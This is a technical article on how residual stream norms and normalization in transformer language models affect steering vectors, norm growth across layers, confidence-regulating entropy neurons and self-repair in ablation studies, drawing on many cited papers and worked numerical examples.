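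### Sensitivity to a small added vector

The turning angle describes the stream, but the next sublayer receives the normalized stream. For a small added vector v, a derivative gives the effect directly. The Jacobian of a function is the matrix of its derivatives, and multiplying it by v gives the approximate change in the output. For RMSNorm with gain 1 and negligible ε, *Chaos in reason* (2026) gives it as

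J(x) = (√d / ‖x‖) · (I − x·xᵀ / ‖x‖²)

The bracket removes the part of v that lies along the stream, since that part changes only the length. The factor in front multiplies the rest by √d/‖x‖, so the effect of a given v is inversely proportional to the norm of the stream.

The vector (4, 2, 0, 2) has norm 4.90, so normalization multiplies it by 2/4.90, or 0.41. Adding (0, 0, 0.1, 0), which is perpendicular to it, changes the third entry of the normalized vector from 0 to 0.041. Adding the same vector to (40, 20, 0, 20) changes that entry to only 0.0041. Adding (0.4, 0.2, 0, 0.2), which is parallel to both vectors, doesn't change the normalized vector in either case.

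Lengthening the stream makes its normalized version less sensitive to an added vector of fixed size, but not to differences already in the stream. If two prompts give slightly different streams at some layer and the researcher doubles both, the difference doubles and the factor in front of the Jacobian halves, so the normalized streams differ by as much as before.

LayerNorm behaves in nearly the same way. Its Jacobian also removes changes to the mean of the entries and contains 1/σ in place of √d/‖x‖. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) includes ε and shows that, before the gain, LayerNorm cannot amplify an added vector by more than 1/√ε (about 316 for ε = 0.00001), so sensitivity stops rising once the stream is short enough.

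Some models add a position vector to each token's embedding to mark where the token stands, which allows a direct test. *Directional Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation* trained a small network to recover a token's position from the first normalized vector. The network was right every time on ordinary embeddings. When the researchers multiplied one token's embedding by factors up to 16 before adding the position vector, accuracy fell quickly once the embedding was longer than normal, and it was close to zero for the very long embeddings from textual inversion. The position vector was still in the stream at full size, but it made almost no difference to the normalized vector.

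The same factor shrinks the gradients in training. McClendon and colleagues measured this by removing large coordinates from one token's stream, one at a time, and recording the gradient that reached the stream. The product of the gradient's norm and the stream's root mean square stayed between 0.89 and 0.95, as expected if the two are inversely proportional. But removing the largest coordinate changed the root mean square by only about 5%, so the test covers a narrow range.

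### Steering: doses and saturation

Researchers often try to change a model's behavior by adding a vector to its stream, a method called steering. The vector might be the average difference between streams on joyful and neutral text. It acts like one more write, so its effect depends on its length relative to the stream's.

Let c be the cosine of the angle between the stream h and the steering direction (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular), and let ρ be the norm of the added vector divided by ‖h‖. After the addition the cosine is

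(c + ρ) / √(1 + 2cρ + ρ²)

As ρ grows, this approaches 1, so the normalized stream approaches the normalized steering vector. Increasing the dose further then has almost no effect.

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, tested this with factual questions that Qwen3-1.7B couldn't answer. The model either refused, typically with an opening such as "As of my knowledge cutoff", or made up an answer. Kazei fitted a direction that separates the two cases and added multiples of it to the stream of the last prompt token, after the last block. Streams there have a mean norm of about 1,640. Negative doses point away from refusal:

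| Size of the added vector | Relative to the stream | Mean cosine afterwards | Made-up answers that now open like a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2,000 | −1.2 | −0.73 | 0% |
| −500 | −0.3 | −0.13 | 3% |
| 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 10% |
| 500 | 0.3 | 0.43 | 50% |
| 1,500 | 0.9 | 0.74 | 97% |
| 3,000 | 1.8 | 0.90 | 100% |

The cosines are averages over 549 questions, and the last column comes from 30 questions that the model answered wrongly. Given the average of 0.17, the formula reproduces the other cosines to within 0.01. The first 500 units raise the cosine by 0.26, while the last 1,500 raise it by only 0.16, and a larger dose could add at most another 0.10.

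The saturation is mainly in the first word. At the two largest doses, only 30% of the made-up answers turned into actual refusals, while forcing the model to begin with "As" turned 37% into refusals. The direction matters as well as the dose. On a larger set of 201 wrong answers, a dose of 0.3 produced refusal openings in 35% of cases with the fitted direction, but in 100% with one that Kazei optimized for this purpose.

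Adding a long enough vector can also disrupt the output, whatever the vector's direction. A perpendicular vector 0.3 times as long as the stream (ρ = 0.3) turns the stream by 17°, and one 1.2 times as long turns it by 50°. Kazei tried three random directions on 30 questions that the model had refused. At ρ = 0.3, the model still refused nearly all of them. At ρ = 1.2, one of the directions made the model answer 16 of the 30 wrongly.

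A dose that works in one model can be negligible or destructive in another. Kazei's three models had mean norms of 1,640, 326 and 39 where the vector was added. A perpendicular vector of norm 300 would turn these streams by 10°, 43° and 83°. In Llama 3.2 3B, where the mean norm was 39, doses of +300 and −300 both turned most of the 12 made-up answers into apparent refusals, so the effect came from the added vector's size, not its direction. Kazei recommends repeating the test with doses of 20 to 40.

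*Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026) found that a dose that steers an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model changed only 13 of 1,624 answers in Gemma-3-4B, about as many as a random vector did (12). Gemma's streams are on a much larger scale, so the dose was only 0.02 of the typical difference between the study's groups of clinical concepts. Raising it to 0.55 of that difference changed 118 answers. Without comparing the scales, readers could have mistaken the first result for evidence that Gemma doesn't use the steering direction.

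The normalization might also explain a result in *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), which trained steering vectors for single layers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found that those at layers 23 and 24 did worse than their neighbors. Inserting the layer-24 vector just after the input normalization of layer 25, instead of before it, largely removed the gap. But the shrinking by 1/‖x‖ is probably not the whole explanation, since training could have compensated by making the vector longer.

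When a researcher steers at an earlier layer, the remaining sublayers still add their writes, but Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) prove in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* that the effect still saturates. A short version of the argument uses the rescaling identity. The stream h + αv has the same direction as v + h/α, so replacing the first with the second leaves the logits unchanged if all the later writes are also divided by α. As α grows, the original stream and the later writes both lose influence, and the logits approach W_U N(v) whatever the prompt was.

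The experiments covered eleven models, mostly with steering at a middle layer. Weak steering in either direction made the models worse at predicting ordinary text, and the error rose roughly with the square of the steering strength. Under strong steering the error leveled off, as it should if the output no longer depended on the prompt. The most likely next words then matched the steered concept, such as "happiness" and "ecstatic" for joy, or "algebra" and "Pythagorean" for math. As the steering got stronger, most of these words became more likely and then less likely again, as the probability concentrated on a few of them.

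Kazei, by contrast, argues that the saturation argument holds only when the vector goes directly into the final normalization, not when it is added at an earlier layer. In Gemma 2 2B, steering at layer 19 with a vector 6 times the stream's norm turned 87% of made-up answers into refusals, but a vector 25 times the norm turned only 57%. These results are consistent with the proof, which covers vectors that grow without limit but doesn't establish how large they must be before the output settles. The blocks after layer 19 receive an input close to the pure steering vector, which is unlike anything in training, and what they add to the stream could still be large enough to affect the output. Kazei also steered only the last prompt token, so the limit would determine only the first word of the answer.

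## How the norm grows with depth and what that does to comparisons

In most pre-norm models the stream gets longer from block to block, so the same norm can be unusually large at one depth and unusually small at another. Addition itself favors this growth. If a stream of norm n receives a write of norm m at an angle φ, the new norm satisfies

(new norm)² = n² + m² + 2nm·cos φ

If a write of norm 10 is added to a stream of norm 100, the new norm is 110 if the write points the same way as the stream, 90 if it points the opposite way and 100.5 if it is perpendicular. To leave the norm unchanged, the write has to point slightly against the stream. The cosine between them must be −m/(2n), where m is the norm of the write and n is the norm of the stream, which gives −0.05 here. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.016 in size, so a write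 of this size that is unrelated to the stream increases the norm more than 99.9% of the time. The norm can stay level across layers only if writes systematically point against the stream.

How fast the norm grows depends on the size and direction of the writes. Franke, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2025), in *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers*, consider independent random writes of norm 1. These are nearly perpendicular, so their squares add up and the norm after L writes is about √L. Figliolia and Millidge point out that early in training the writes tend to point in roughly the same direction as the embedding, which makes the norm grow in proportion to L instead. If each write is a fixed fraction of the current stream, the growth is exponential. The table starts from a stream of norm 1 and adds 64 writes, the number in Llama 3 8B:

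| Writes | Final norm | Relative size of the last write | Turn from the last write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm 1, perpendicular to the stream | 8.1 | 12.5% | 7.1° |
| Norm 1, parallel to the stream | 65 | 1.6% | 0° |
| 21% of the stream, perpendicular to it | 4.1 | 21% | 12° |

The parallel writes produce by far the longest stream and never turn it at all.

### Exponential growth in GPT-2 XL

In GPT-2 XL, an older open model from OpenAI with 48 blocks, the norm grows almost exponentially. From block 5 to block 41 it rises by a factor of about 1.045 per block, or about 4.9 in total. If both writes in a block were perpendicular to the stream, each would have to be 21% as long as the stream to produce this growth. The actual writes are shorter, so they must point partly along the stream, and that part of each write lengthens the stream without turning it.

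Normalization makes this growth puzzling at first. Every sublayer receives an input of about the same length, yet later sublayers write longer vectors. Either their weights produce longer outputs from any input, or the directions of the streams change with depth in a way that does. The evidence from GPT-2 XL mostly favors the weights:

- In attention, the product of the value and output matrices grows with depth at about the same rate as the actual writes.
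- In the MLPs, random vectors drawn from the same distribution at every depth produce outputs that grow as fast as the real writes between blocks 30 and 43.
- No single MLP weight matrix grows at this rate. Between about blocks 5 and 20, part of the growth comes from a rising share of active hidden units.

The test with random vectors is rough, because random vectors activate about four times as many hidden units as real residual streams do and produce outputs with much larger norms.

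Some of the growth may come from the gains in the normalization layers, which the measurements on GPT-2 XL count as part of the weight matrices. Franke and colleagues suspect this in their own models, where regularization keeps the weights small. In *LayerRoPE*, Srivastava and Kanan (2026) examined the gains of 16 pretrained models from nine families and found that the gains in front of the MLPs tend to grow with depth. In Llama 2 7B, about 99% of the coordinates follow nearly the same upward path. Srivastava and Kanan interpret this as a code that marks each layer's position. But the gains could also grow because later blocks need to write longer vectors to affect a longer stream, and the size of the gains alone doesn't distinguish the two explanations.

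The norm doesn't grow the same way for every token or in every model. For the first token of a prompt, it grows very fast in the early layers, and in some models from the research group EleutherAI, it falls over part of the network.

### Outweighing old content

One possible reason the norm grows is that a pre-norm model can outweigh old content more easily than it can cancel it. Suppose a later sublayer needs to remove a vector v that an earlier one wrote. It receives v only in normalized form, as v·√d/‖x‖ under RMSNorm with gain 1. To write exactly −v, it would have to multiply this by −‖x‖/√d, but it doesn't receive ‖x‖, so its weights can at best be right for a typical norm.

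The resulting error could be large. Figliolia and Millidge sorted the streams at each layer into 32,000 clusters of similar direction and compared the norms within each cluster. In their standard 18-layer model, the 10th percentile was on average 0.72 times the cluster's mean norm, and the 90th percentile was 1.30 times. A sublayer calibrated to the mean would subtract about 1.38·v from a stream at the 10th percentile, leaving −0.38·v. At the 90th percentile it would subtract only 0.77·v. These figures assume that the sublayer can't use the remaining differences in direction within a cluster to adjust for the norm, which is probably too pessimistic.

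A model can outweigh v without using the norm of each token's stream. If the stream grows by 4.5% per block, an old write's share of it halves in about 16 blocks. Weight decay complicates this explanation because it penalizes large weights, so training should discourage the growth unless it lowers the prediction error. However, many training setups exempt the gains from weight decay, which would reduce the penalty on growth. The idea that streams grow because this helps outweigh old content remains a guess.

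The growth also suggests that late layers depend little on early writes. Suppose the first MLP adds a write of norm 5 to a stream of norm 100. After 30 blocks of 5% growth, the stream has norm 432 and the write's relative size has dropped from 5% to 1.2%. If this made old writes irrelevant, a model would have an effective layer horizon, meaning a number k such that the model works about as well when each layer reads only the writes of the previous k layers. A short horizon would make it much easier to trace which layers depend on which.

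In GPT-2 XL, imposing a very short horizon raises the loss, a measure of prediction error, from 3.14 to nearly 9. As the horizon lengthens, the loss falls smoothly back toward normal, most steeply between 10 and 25 layers. This is consistent with older writes gradually becoming less important. GPT-2 small, with only 12 blocks, seems too shallow to show the effect.

However, part of the improvement is automatic, because with a horizon of 25, the first 25 or so blocks of GPT-2 XL still read everything written before them, and only the other half of the network loses any input. Imposing the horizon only from block 20 onwards would separate the two effects for horizons up to 20. The norm argument is also incomplete, because a sublayer can have large weights for one direction, so a write that makes up 1.2% of the stream may still have a strong effect.

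### Relative write size in Llama and Qwen

Csordás and colleagues measured relative write size for whole blocks as well as for single sublayers. For a block, they added the two sublayers' writes and divided the norm of the sum by the norm of the stream at the start of the block.

In an untrained pre-norm model, all writes to the residual stream have about the same expected norm, so they get smaller relative to the stream as it grows. Training could offset this with larger weights in later layers, but weight decay penalizes large weights. In Llama 3.1 70B, both the stream and the writes grow with depth, but the writes grow more slowly. Relative write size drops near the middle, most sharply for attention, and rises again in the last few layers. The 8B and 405B versions show a similar pattern.

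Csordás and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between each write and the residual stream it is added to. In Llama 3.1 70B, it is close to zero in the first layer, then mostly positive for some layers and mostly negative for the rest of the first half. It turns positive around the middle, at about the depth where the relative write size drops.

The sign of the cosine between a write and the stream affects the stream's norm much more than how far the stream turns. Suppose a write is 10% as long as the stream. With a cosine of +0.3, it turns the stream by 5.3° and lengthens it by 3.4%, while with a cosine of −0.3, it turns the stream by 5.6° and shortens it by 2.5%. After ten such writes, the norm would be up by 40% in the first case and down by 23% in the second, despite the nearly equal turns. A rising norm is therefore a poor measure of how much the layers are changing the stream's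 direction.

Csordás and colleagues also skipped a layer for all tokens up to a chosen position and measured the effect on later tokens. Layers in the second half had almost no effect, apart from a few at the very top. Logit lens predictions also start to match the final prediction more closely from about the middle of the network. As noted earlier, skipping a late layer changes the final prediction about as much as skipping an early one. Together, these results suggest that the late writes mostly refine the prediction for the current token.

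In the Qwen 3 models, late layers' writes stay larger relative to the residual stream than in Llama. Qwen 3 32B seems to use all its layers, and its early layers appear less important than its late ones. So not all pre-norm models have small relative writes in their second half.

### Designs that limit the growth

If norm growth weakens the late layers, limiting it should improve performance. Several new designs limit norm growth and perform better, but most of them also change other things.

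Franke and colleagues replace the plain addition with an interpolation. If h is the stream and w is the write rescaled to length 1, their model, anGPT, computes

h ← ν · (h + α(w − h))

where α is a learned vector of weights, one per coordinate, and the factor ν keeps the length roughly constant. Each step thus scales down the old content before it adds the new. In a model with 0.5 billion parameters this largely prevented the growth, while the norm in a standard model rose exponentially with depth. An earlier design called nGPT removes the growth completely by normalizing the stream after every step.

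Measured by the data needed, anGPT trained about 1.4 times as fast as a standard model that also normalizes queries and keys, and nGPT about 1.29 times as fast. Each training step took about 3% longer for anGPT and 10% longer for nGPT. anGPT's loss fell with scale at almost the same rate as the standard model's, so its advantage didn't grow in larger models. Franke and colleagues didn't test performance on downstream tasks. anGPT also bounds the size of the weights and needs no weight decay, so the smaller norm of its residual stream may not be the cause of the gain.

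Figliolia and Millidge's norm-agnostic model, NAG, keeps the stream at a fixed length and stores its norm as a separate number. It removes the part of each write that lies along the stream and rescales the rest to a controlled fraction r of the stream's norm. Each write then turns the stream by exactly arctan(r) and multiplies the stored norm by √(1 + r²). An earlier version without the removal step was unstable because writes along the stream compounded from layer to layer.

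With 18 layers, the standard model's norm was about 120 times that of its NAG counterpart. This ratio compares two separately trained models, not the first and last layers of one, and it is hard to interpret by itself because the absolute scale of a stream is arbitrary. The angles by which the layers turn the stream are more informative. Figliolia and Millidge found that their sum grew roughly in proportion to depth in NAG but leveled off in the standard models.

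The experiments compared the two designs at five depths from 18 to 40 layers, with about 900 million parameters per model. NAG had a lower training loss at every depth, by the widest margins in the deepest models. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the plausible continuation of a passage, NAG's accuracy was 51.7% against 50.8% at 18 layers and 53.4% against 51.5% at 40 layers. Results on six other tests were mixed. NAG also multiplies its logits by the stored norm, so the norm directly affects how confident its predictions are, unlike in ordinary pre-norm.

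Attention Residuals, the weighted average that Kimi K3 uses in place of the plain sum, also limits the length. Its weights add up to one, so the input to a layer can't be longer than the longest vector in the average. The formula in *Depth Memory* normalizes the earlier outputs when it computes the weights, so their raw lengths don't determine the weights. But it averages the outputs at full length, so a long one still counts for more than a short one with the same weight. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), which describes another model with this design, notes that the learned gain in that normalization can bring back differences in length. The model's developers kept the gain because it improved performance.

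In *Attention Residuals*, Kimi Team (2026) trained a model with 48 billion parameters this way on 1.4 trillion tokens. The layers' outputs became more uniform in size across depth, and the model did better on every task in the evaluation. In *Delta Attention Residuals*, Luo, Cai and Hu (2026) reimplemented the method and got a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) 6.9% worse than a standard model's at about 1 billion parameters and 6.6% worse at 7.6 billion. But their reimplementation averages over the running streams, while the formula in *Depth Memory* averages over separate layer outputs, so the result is weak evidence against the original method.

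Luo and colleagues propose a variant that keeps the ordinary sum as the stream, but each sublayer reads the stream plus a weighted average of earlier writes. This improved perplexity by 1.7% to 8.2% over standard models, so giving layers better access to earlier writes can help even without a limit on the stream's norm.

Srivastava and Kanan provide the clearest evidence against treating length as the problem. Their method, LayerRoPE, scales each block's input and output by learned gains that follow a simple function of depth. After training, these gains shrink the blocks' inputs and enlarge their outputs. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the final stream had four times the variance of an ordinary pre-norm model's, so it was about twice as long. It was nearly four times as long as with LayerNorm Scaling, a method that restrains the growth by shrinking the normalized inputs of deeper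 layers.

This model still had the lowest loss of the designs compared. It averaged 52.6% accuracy on eight tests, against 48.0% for ordinary pre-norm and 50.9% for LayerNorm Scaling. In a separate series of narrow models with 48 to 512 layers, LayerRoPE had the lowest loss at every depth, while ordinary pre-norm stopped improving after 256 layers and got worse at 512.

NAG and LayerRoPE both improve on standard models, though one has a much smaller residual stream norm and the other a larger one. Both control how strongly each layer acts on the stream, which probably matters more than the absolute size of the norm.

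### Comparing layers, tokens and models

A norm has to be compared with others from the same layer. Suppose GPT-2 XL's streams had an average norm of 50 at block 5. At a growth rate of 1.045 per block, the average at block 41 would be about 244, so a stream of norm 100 would be twice the average at block 5 but less than half the average at block 41. Dividing each norm by the average for its layer removes this trend, but the result doesn't show whether the norm has any effect.

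Norms also vary between tokens. In the models that Figliolia and Millidge measured, norms 20% or 30% above or below the average were common, even among streams with similar directions. A single arithmetic token with norm 60 would therefore not be unusual in a layer where the average is 50. Comparing averages over many tokens can still be reliable if both groups contain similar kinds of tokens and exclude the first token, whose norm is often far larger than the rest.

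Raw norms can't be compared between models because their scale is arbitrary. Relative write sizes and angles don't depend on that scale, but they do depend on the number of layers, since a deeper model can spread the same total change over more, smaller writes.

Even within one model, the choice of measure can decide which of two layers seems to do more. Suppose a researcher compares an MLP in block 10 with one in block 40:

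| | Block 10 | Block 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Norm of the stream before the write | 50 | 200 |
| Norm of the write | 20 | 40 |
| Cosine between write and stream | 0.9 | 0 |
| Relative write size | 40% | 20% |
| Increase in the stream's norm | 37% | 2% |
| Turn | 7.3° | 11.3° |

Block 40 has the longer stream and the longer write, so it ranks first by raw norm. Block 10 ranks first by relative write size, because its ratio of write norm to stream norm is twice block 40's. But most of block 10's write only lengthens the stream, so block 40 ranks first by the angle each write turns the stream.

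Adding up a block's writes can change the order again. If attention writes 10% of the stream and the MLP then writes 8% in the opposite direction, the block as a whole changes the stream by only 2%.

The angle is the best of these measures for predicting what the next sublayer receives, because normalization removes the length. But two updates that each turn the residual stream by 10° can affect the output very differently, depending on whether the later weights respond to the direction of the change.

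## Cases in which the size of the stream affects the output

Multiplying the whole stream by a number doesn't change the next sublayer's input. In a running model, however, the stream gets longer when sublayers add vectors to it, and the existing content becomes a smaller share of the total. That content is then smaller after normalization, which can change the output even though no sublayer has modified the content itself.

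### Neurons that regulate confidence

The clearest example is at the end of the network. A neuron is one hidden unit of an MLP, and the MLP adds the neuron's output vector, a column of the down-projection, to the stream in proportion to the neuron's activation. Most neurons in the last block raise the logits of some next tokens relative to others. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied a few that have unusually long output vectors but hardly change any logit directly. Weight decay should shrink such vectors during training unless they are useful. Stolfo and colleagues call these neurons entropy neurons, after entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probabilities, and others call them confidence neurons.

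Suppose the final stream x has norm n, and a neuron adds a vector w that also has norm n, is perpendicular to x and lies in a direction that the unembedding ignores, so W_U w = 0. The new stream has norm √2·n. Under RMSNorm with gain 1 and negligible ε, the new logits are

W_U (x + w) · √d / (√2·n) = (1/√2) · W_U x · √d / n

so every logit is 1.41 times smaller than before. If there are only two candidate tokens and their logits differ by 4, the gap shrinks to 2.83 and the top token's probability falls from 0.982 to 0.944. The order of the tokens stays the same. For a perpendicular write of any norm m, the logits shrink by the factor 1/√(1 + (m/n)²):

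| Write relative to the stream (m/n) | Turn | Logit gap | Top probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 4 | 0.982 |
| 0.25 | 14° | 3.88 | 0.980 |
| 0.5 | 27° | 3.58 | 0.973 |
| 1 | 45° | 2.83 | 0.944 |
| 2 | 63° | 1.79 | 0.857 |
| 3 | 72° | 1.26 | 0.780 |

Adding a short vector to the stream has almost no effect, which would explain why these neurons have long output vectors. Multiplying x by √2 would also give a stream of norm √2·n, but the logit gap would stay at 4. The neuron shrinks the logits because it turns the stream toward a direction that the unembedding maps to roughly zero.

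The same mechanism can make the model more confident. Suppose the final stream consists of a part of norm 60 that affects the logits and a perpendicular part of norm 45 that doesn't, for a total norm of 75. If a neuron cancels the second part, the norm drops to 60 and all the logits grow by a factor of 1.25. A gap of 4 becomes 5, and the top probability rises from 0.982 to 0.993.

This requires directions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero, and GPT-2 Small has about a dozen. Its unembedding matrix turns a stream of 768 numbers into 50,257 logits. Stolfo and colleagues used singular value decomposition to find a set of perpendicular directions in the stream and measure how strongly the matrix stretches each one. When the directions are ranked from most to least stretched, the amount of stretching drops sharply to near zero at around the 755th, and the entropy neurons write almost exclusively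 to the directions after that.

Dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network, may help create such directions. A version of Pythia-160M trained with dropout had lower singular values than one trained the same way without it, especially among the ten or so smallest.

Stolfo and colleagues tested whether these neurons act through the normalization scale by ablating them in two ways. They first replaced a neuron's activation with its average over many texts, let the model finish normally and measured how much the loss changed on each token. They then repeated this with the final normalization scale held at its value from the unmodified run. The second ablation still removes the neuron's direct contribution to the logits, but keeps its effect through the normalization scale.

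For 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small, the two ablations gave about the same result. For six entropy neurons, holding the scale fixed removed much of the effect, and sometimes nearly all of it. Changes in the scale accounted for about 80% of entropy neurons' effect on the loss in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2. The share was only 30% to 40% in Pythia and Gemma, so entropy neurons in those models must also work in some other way. These shares are based on averages of absolute changes, so they don't split the effect exactly.

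Ablating entropy neurons changed the entropy of the predictions a lot but rarely changed which token was most likely, as expected from the algebra. GPT-2 Small's strongest entropy neuron seems to work as a hedge. It slightly raises the loss when the model is right and prevents large losses when the model is confidently wrong. In one text, the model was nearly certain that "Mes" would continue as "otherapy", which was wrong, and the neuron's high activation limited the loss.

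The neuron is also active on repeated text, where the model can often copy the next token from the earlier copy. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small passages of 100 tokens twice in a row and, during the repetition, prevented the neuron from exceeding its average activation on the first copy. The entropy of the predictions dropped by up to 70%. In ordinary text with a repeated phrase of six tokens, the drop was at most 20%. The neuron responds to attention heads that detect repetition. When the researchers disabled three of these heads by forcing them to attend only to the first token, the neuron's activation fell nearly to its level on the first copy.

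An entropy neuron affects the output through the length of the stream, but a large final norm still doesn't mean that the model's output is uncertain. A write in a direction that the unembedding responds to strongly can both lengthen the stream and widen the logit gap. The effect of a longer final stream on confidence depends on which part of the stream grew.

### Self-repair through the normalization scale

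The final normalization also complicates ablation experiments unrelated to confidence. Researchers ablate a component, such as an attention head, to measure how much the prediction depends on it. The prediction often worsens less than expected from the component's direct contribution to the logits, an effect called self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024) found in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that the normalization scale accounts for a substantial part of self-repair, though they had expected later attention heads and MLPs to account for nearly all of it.

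Let S be the final normalization scale before the ablation and S′ the scale after it. If no later component reacts, the correct token's logit changes by

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct contribution at the original scale. If the ablation shortens the stream, S/S′ is greater than 1, and the first term raises the logit.

Suppose the correct token's logit, measured relative to the vocabulary average, is 15, and the head contributes 0.5 of it. If ablating the head reduces the scale from S to S′, with S/S′ = 1.02, the logit falls to 1.02 × 14.5 = 14.79. It drops by 0.21 instead of 0.5, so a change of about 2% in the scale seems to repair 58% of the damage.

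This repair has much less effect on the probabilities. If a competing token has a logit of 13 that the head doesn't affect, that logit still rises to 13.26, because the smaller scale enlarges all logits. The ablation therefore shrinks the gap between the two tokens from 2 to 1.53, compared with 1.50 at a fixed scale, so the change in scale restores only 6% of the lost gap. Measuring self-repair on the correct token's logit can greatly overstate how well the model recovers its preference for that token.

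An ablation tends to shorten the stream because a head that strongly supports the correct token often writes in the same direction as other components that support it. Removing the head's output takes away length, and a replacement from unrelated text is unlikely to add as much back. Rushing and Nanda studied one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, which they chose because it shows the effect well, on the 2% of tokens where its direct contribution was largest. The scale fell on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, on 99% when they replaced it with its average output, and on all of them when they set it to zero.

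Pythia-160M also allows a cleaner test, because each block runs its attention and its MLP in parallel from the same stream. The output of a head in the last block therefore passes only through the final normalization and the unembedding, so any self-repair must come from a change in the normalization's scale. For one such head, setting the output to zero sometimes raised the correct token's logit, although the head had been contributing positively to that logit.

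Rushing and Nanda estimate that the normalization scale contributes around 30%, but they describe this in one place as a share of a head's direct effect and in another as a share of the self-repair. They limited each token's percentage to between 0 and 100 because the raw ratios were often extreme, and they advise treating the figure as a sign that the effect exists rather than as a measurement. They suggest holding the scale fixed during an ablation, or at least not setting outputs to zero, to avoid confusing the effect with a real reaction by later components.

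An ablation, like an entropy neuron, changes the stream's direction. If the ablation had shortened the final stream by 2% without changing its direction, all the logits would have stayed the same.

### GPT-2 without the division

Another way to find out what the normalization scale contributes is to remove it. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, did this for all four sizes of GPT-2 by replacing the standard deviation in each LayerNorm with a constant, the average standard deviation at that point in the network. Making all the replacements at once ruined the model, so they changed one LayerNorm at a time and trained the model a little further after each change. They also penalized differences between tokens in the final stream's standard deviation.

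On a filtered set of texts, the finished models had a loss between 0.025 and 0.096 higher than the best comparison model of the same size. Longer training didn't close this gap. On the unfiltered set, the largest model, GPT-2 XL, had an average loss of 130 because of a very small number of texts. Its median loss was 1.09, compared with 1.01 for the original.

Baroni and colleagues show that GPT-2 can learn to do without LayerNorm's division. They conclude that LayerNorm can't play a substantial role in language modeling, but the original model could still rely on the division, and two further results suggest that it does.

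The first case is direct logit attribution, a common method for estimating how much a component contributes to a logit. It takes what the component adds to the residual stream and passes it through the final normalization with the scale held fixed. Measuring the actual direct effect requires subtracting the component's output from the stream and recomputing the scale. Baroni and colleagues compared the two for every attention head in GPT-2 Small, using the logit of the correct next token. The average error was 49% of the average size of the actual effect (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%). In the version of the model without LayerNorm, the error was exactly zero, as it must be when the scale is constant. Much of the 49% may come from changes shared by all the logits, in which case the method would estimate differences between tokens' logits more accurately than it estimates a single logit.

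Baroni and colleagues also identified the same three strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium with and without LayerNorm. Replacing these neurons' activations with averages raised the original model's loss but had no effect in the model without LayerNorm, which lacks the division. Part of this difference comes from the extra training, since a control model that had the same training but kept LayerNorm still depended on the neurons, though less than the original did.

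The modified GPT-2 does not divide the stream by its length, so adding a vector that the unembedding ignores no longer shrinks the logits. Multiplying the whole final stream by 1.41, which does not affect the logits in the original, makes the logit gaps 1.41 times larger, except for the part that comes from the bias.

The modified models were also overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, the average entropy of the predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53. The average difference between the model's predicted probability and its accuracy rose to 0.034 from about 0.019 (the paper prints 0.0019, but its confidence interval runs from 0.018 to 0.020). Losing the entropy neurons probably explains some of this. Baroni and colleagues think the increase is too large for that to be the only cause, and suggest that the other sublayers may also work less well on inputs whose length varies.

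### A fixed reference component

Entropy neurons change the normalization scale but don't require any later sublayer to know the norm. As noted earlier, a sublayer could estimate the norm from a coordinate with a fixed value. The same holds for a fixed component c along any direction of length one. After RMSNorm with gain 1, this component is

c · √d / ‖x‖

With LayerNorm, the reference direction must be perpendicular to (1, 1, …, 1), and the formula gives the norm of the stream after centering.

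In a model with streams of 4,096 numbers and c = 5, the normalized reference is 320/‖x‖:

| Norm of the stream | Normalized reference |
|---|---|
| 40 | 8.0 |
| 50 | 6.4 |
| 60 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 3.2 |

A neuron that activates when this value exceeds 6 would respond only to streams with a norm below about 53. In the earlier example, it would activate on the small talk, with norm 50, but not on the arithmetic prompts, with norm 60, so the norm would influence the model's computation.

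A reference would also help with the erasing problem described earlier, in which a sublayer receives an old write v only as v·√d/‖x‖. Dividing this by the normalized reference gives v/c, which doesn't depend on the norm, and multiplying by the known constant c then recovers v at its full size. An MLP doesn't divide exactly, but it could learn an approximation over the range of norms that occur in practice.

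However, this would work only if c varied less than the norm. If c varied by 10% between tokens, the estimated norm would be off by about 10%, and in some models the norms of streams with similar directions commonly differ by only 20% or 30%. Every later sublayer would have to write either nothing along the reference direction or the same amount for every token. The constant could come from a component that all the embeddings share or, in models such as GPT-2, from the biases of the attention units and MLPs.

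The formula is certain, but it is a conjecture that any language model uses it. Researchers have suggested informally that some GPT-2 models keep a very large component along one direction to preserve information about scale. They compare this with StyleGAN, an image generator whose pictures contained small blobs. Its developers suspected that the network created a strong local spike to dominate the statistics used in a normalization step, and so set the scale of everything else. The blobs disappeared when the developers removed that step. This is evidence that a network can control the scale, as entropy neurons do, but it doesn't show that a network reads the scale from a fixed component.

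Some language models do have coordinates that hardly vary. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun et al., 2024) reports single coordinates, mostly at the first token of a prompt, that are thousands of times larger than the rest. In LLaMA2-13B, the largest has a mean of −1,277.5 and a standard deviation of only 14.6 across 100 texts. But these massive activations would be too large to serve as a good reference. When one coordinate makes up nearly the whole length of the stream, its normalized value hardly changes, however much the other coordinates do. In LLaMA2-7B, the two largest coordinates have sizes of about 2,622 and 1,547, so doubling the norm of the rest of the stream from 32 to 64 would change the normalized value of the largest by less than 0.02%.

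A reference would also have to be present at ordinary tokens. Sun and colleagues report 10 coordinates in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B that are large at many tokens and layers. None of these coordinates has a massive activation. They are at most candidates for a reference, because a coordinate can be large without being constant.

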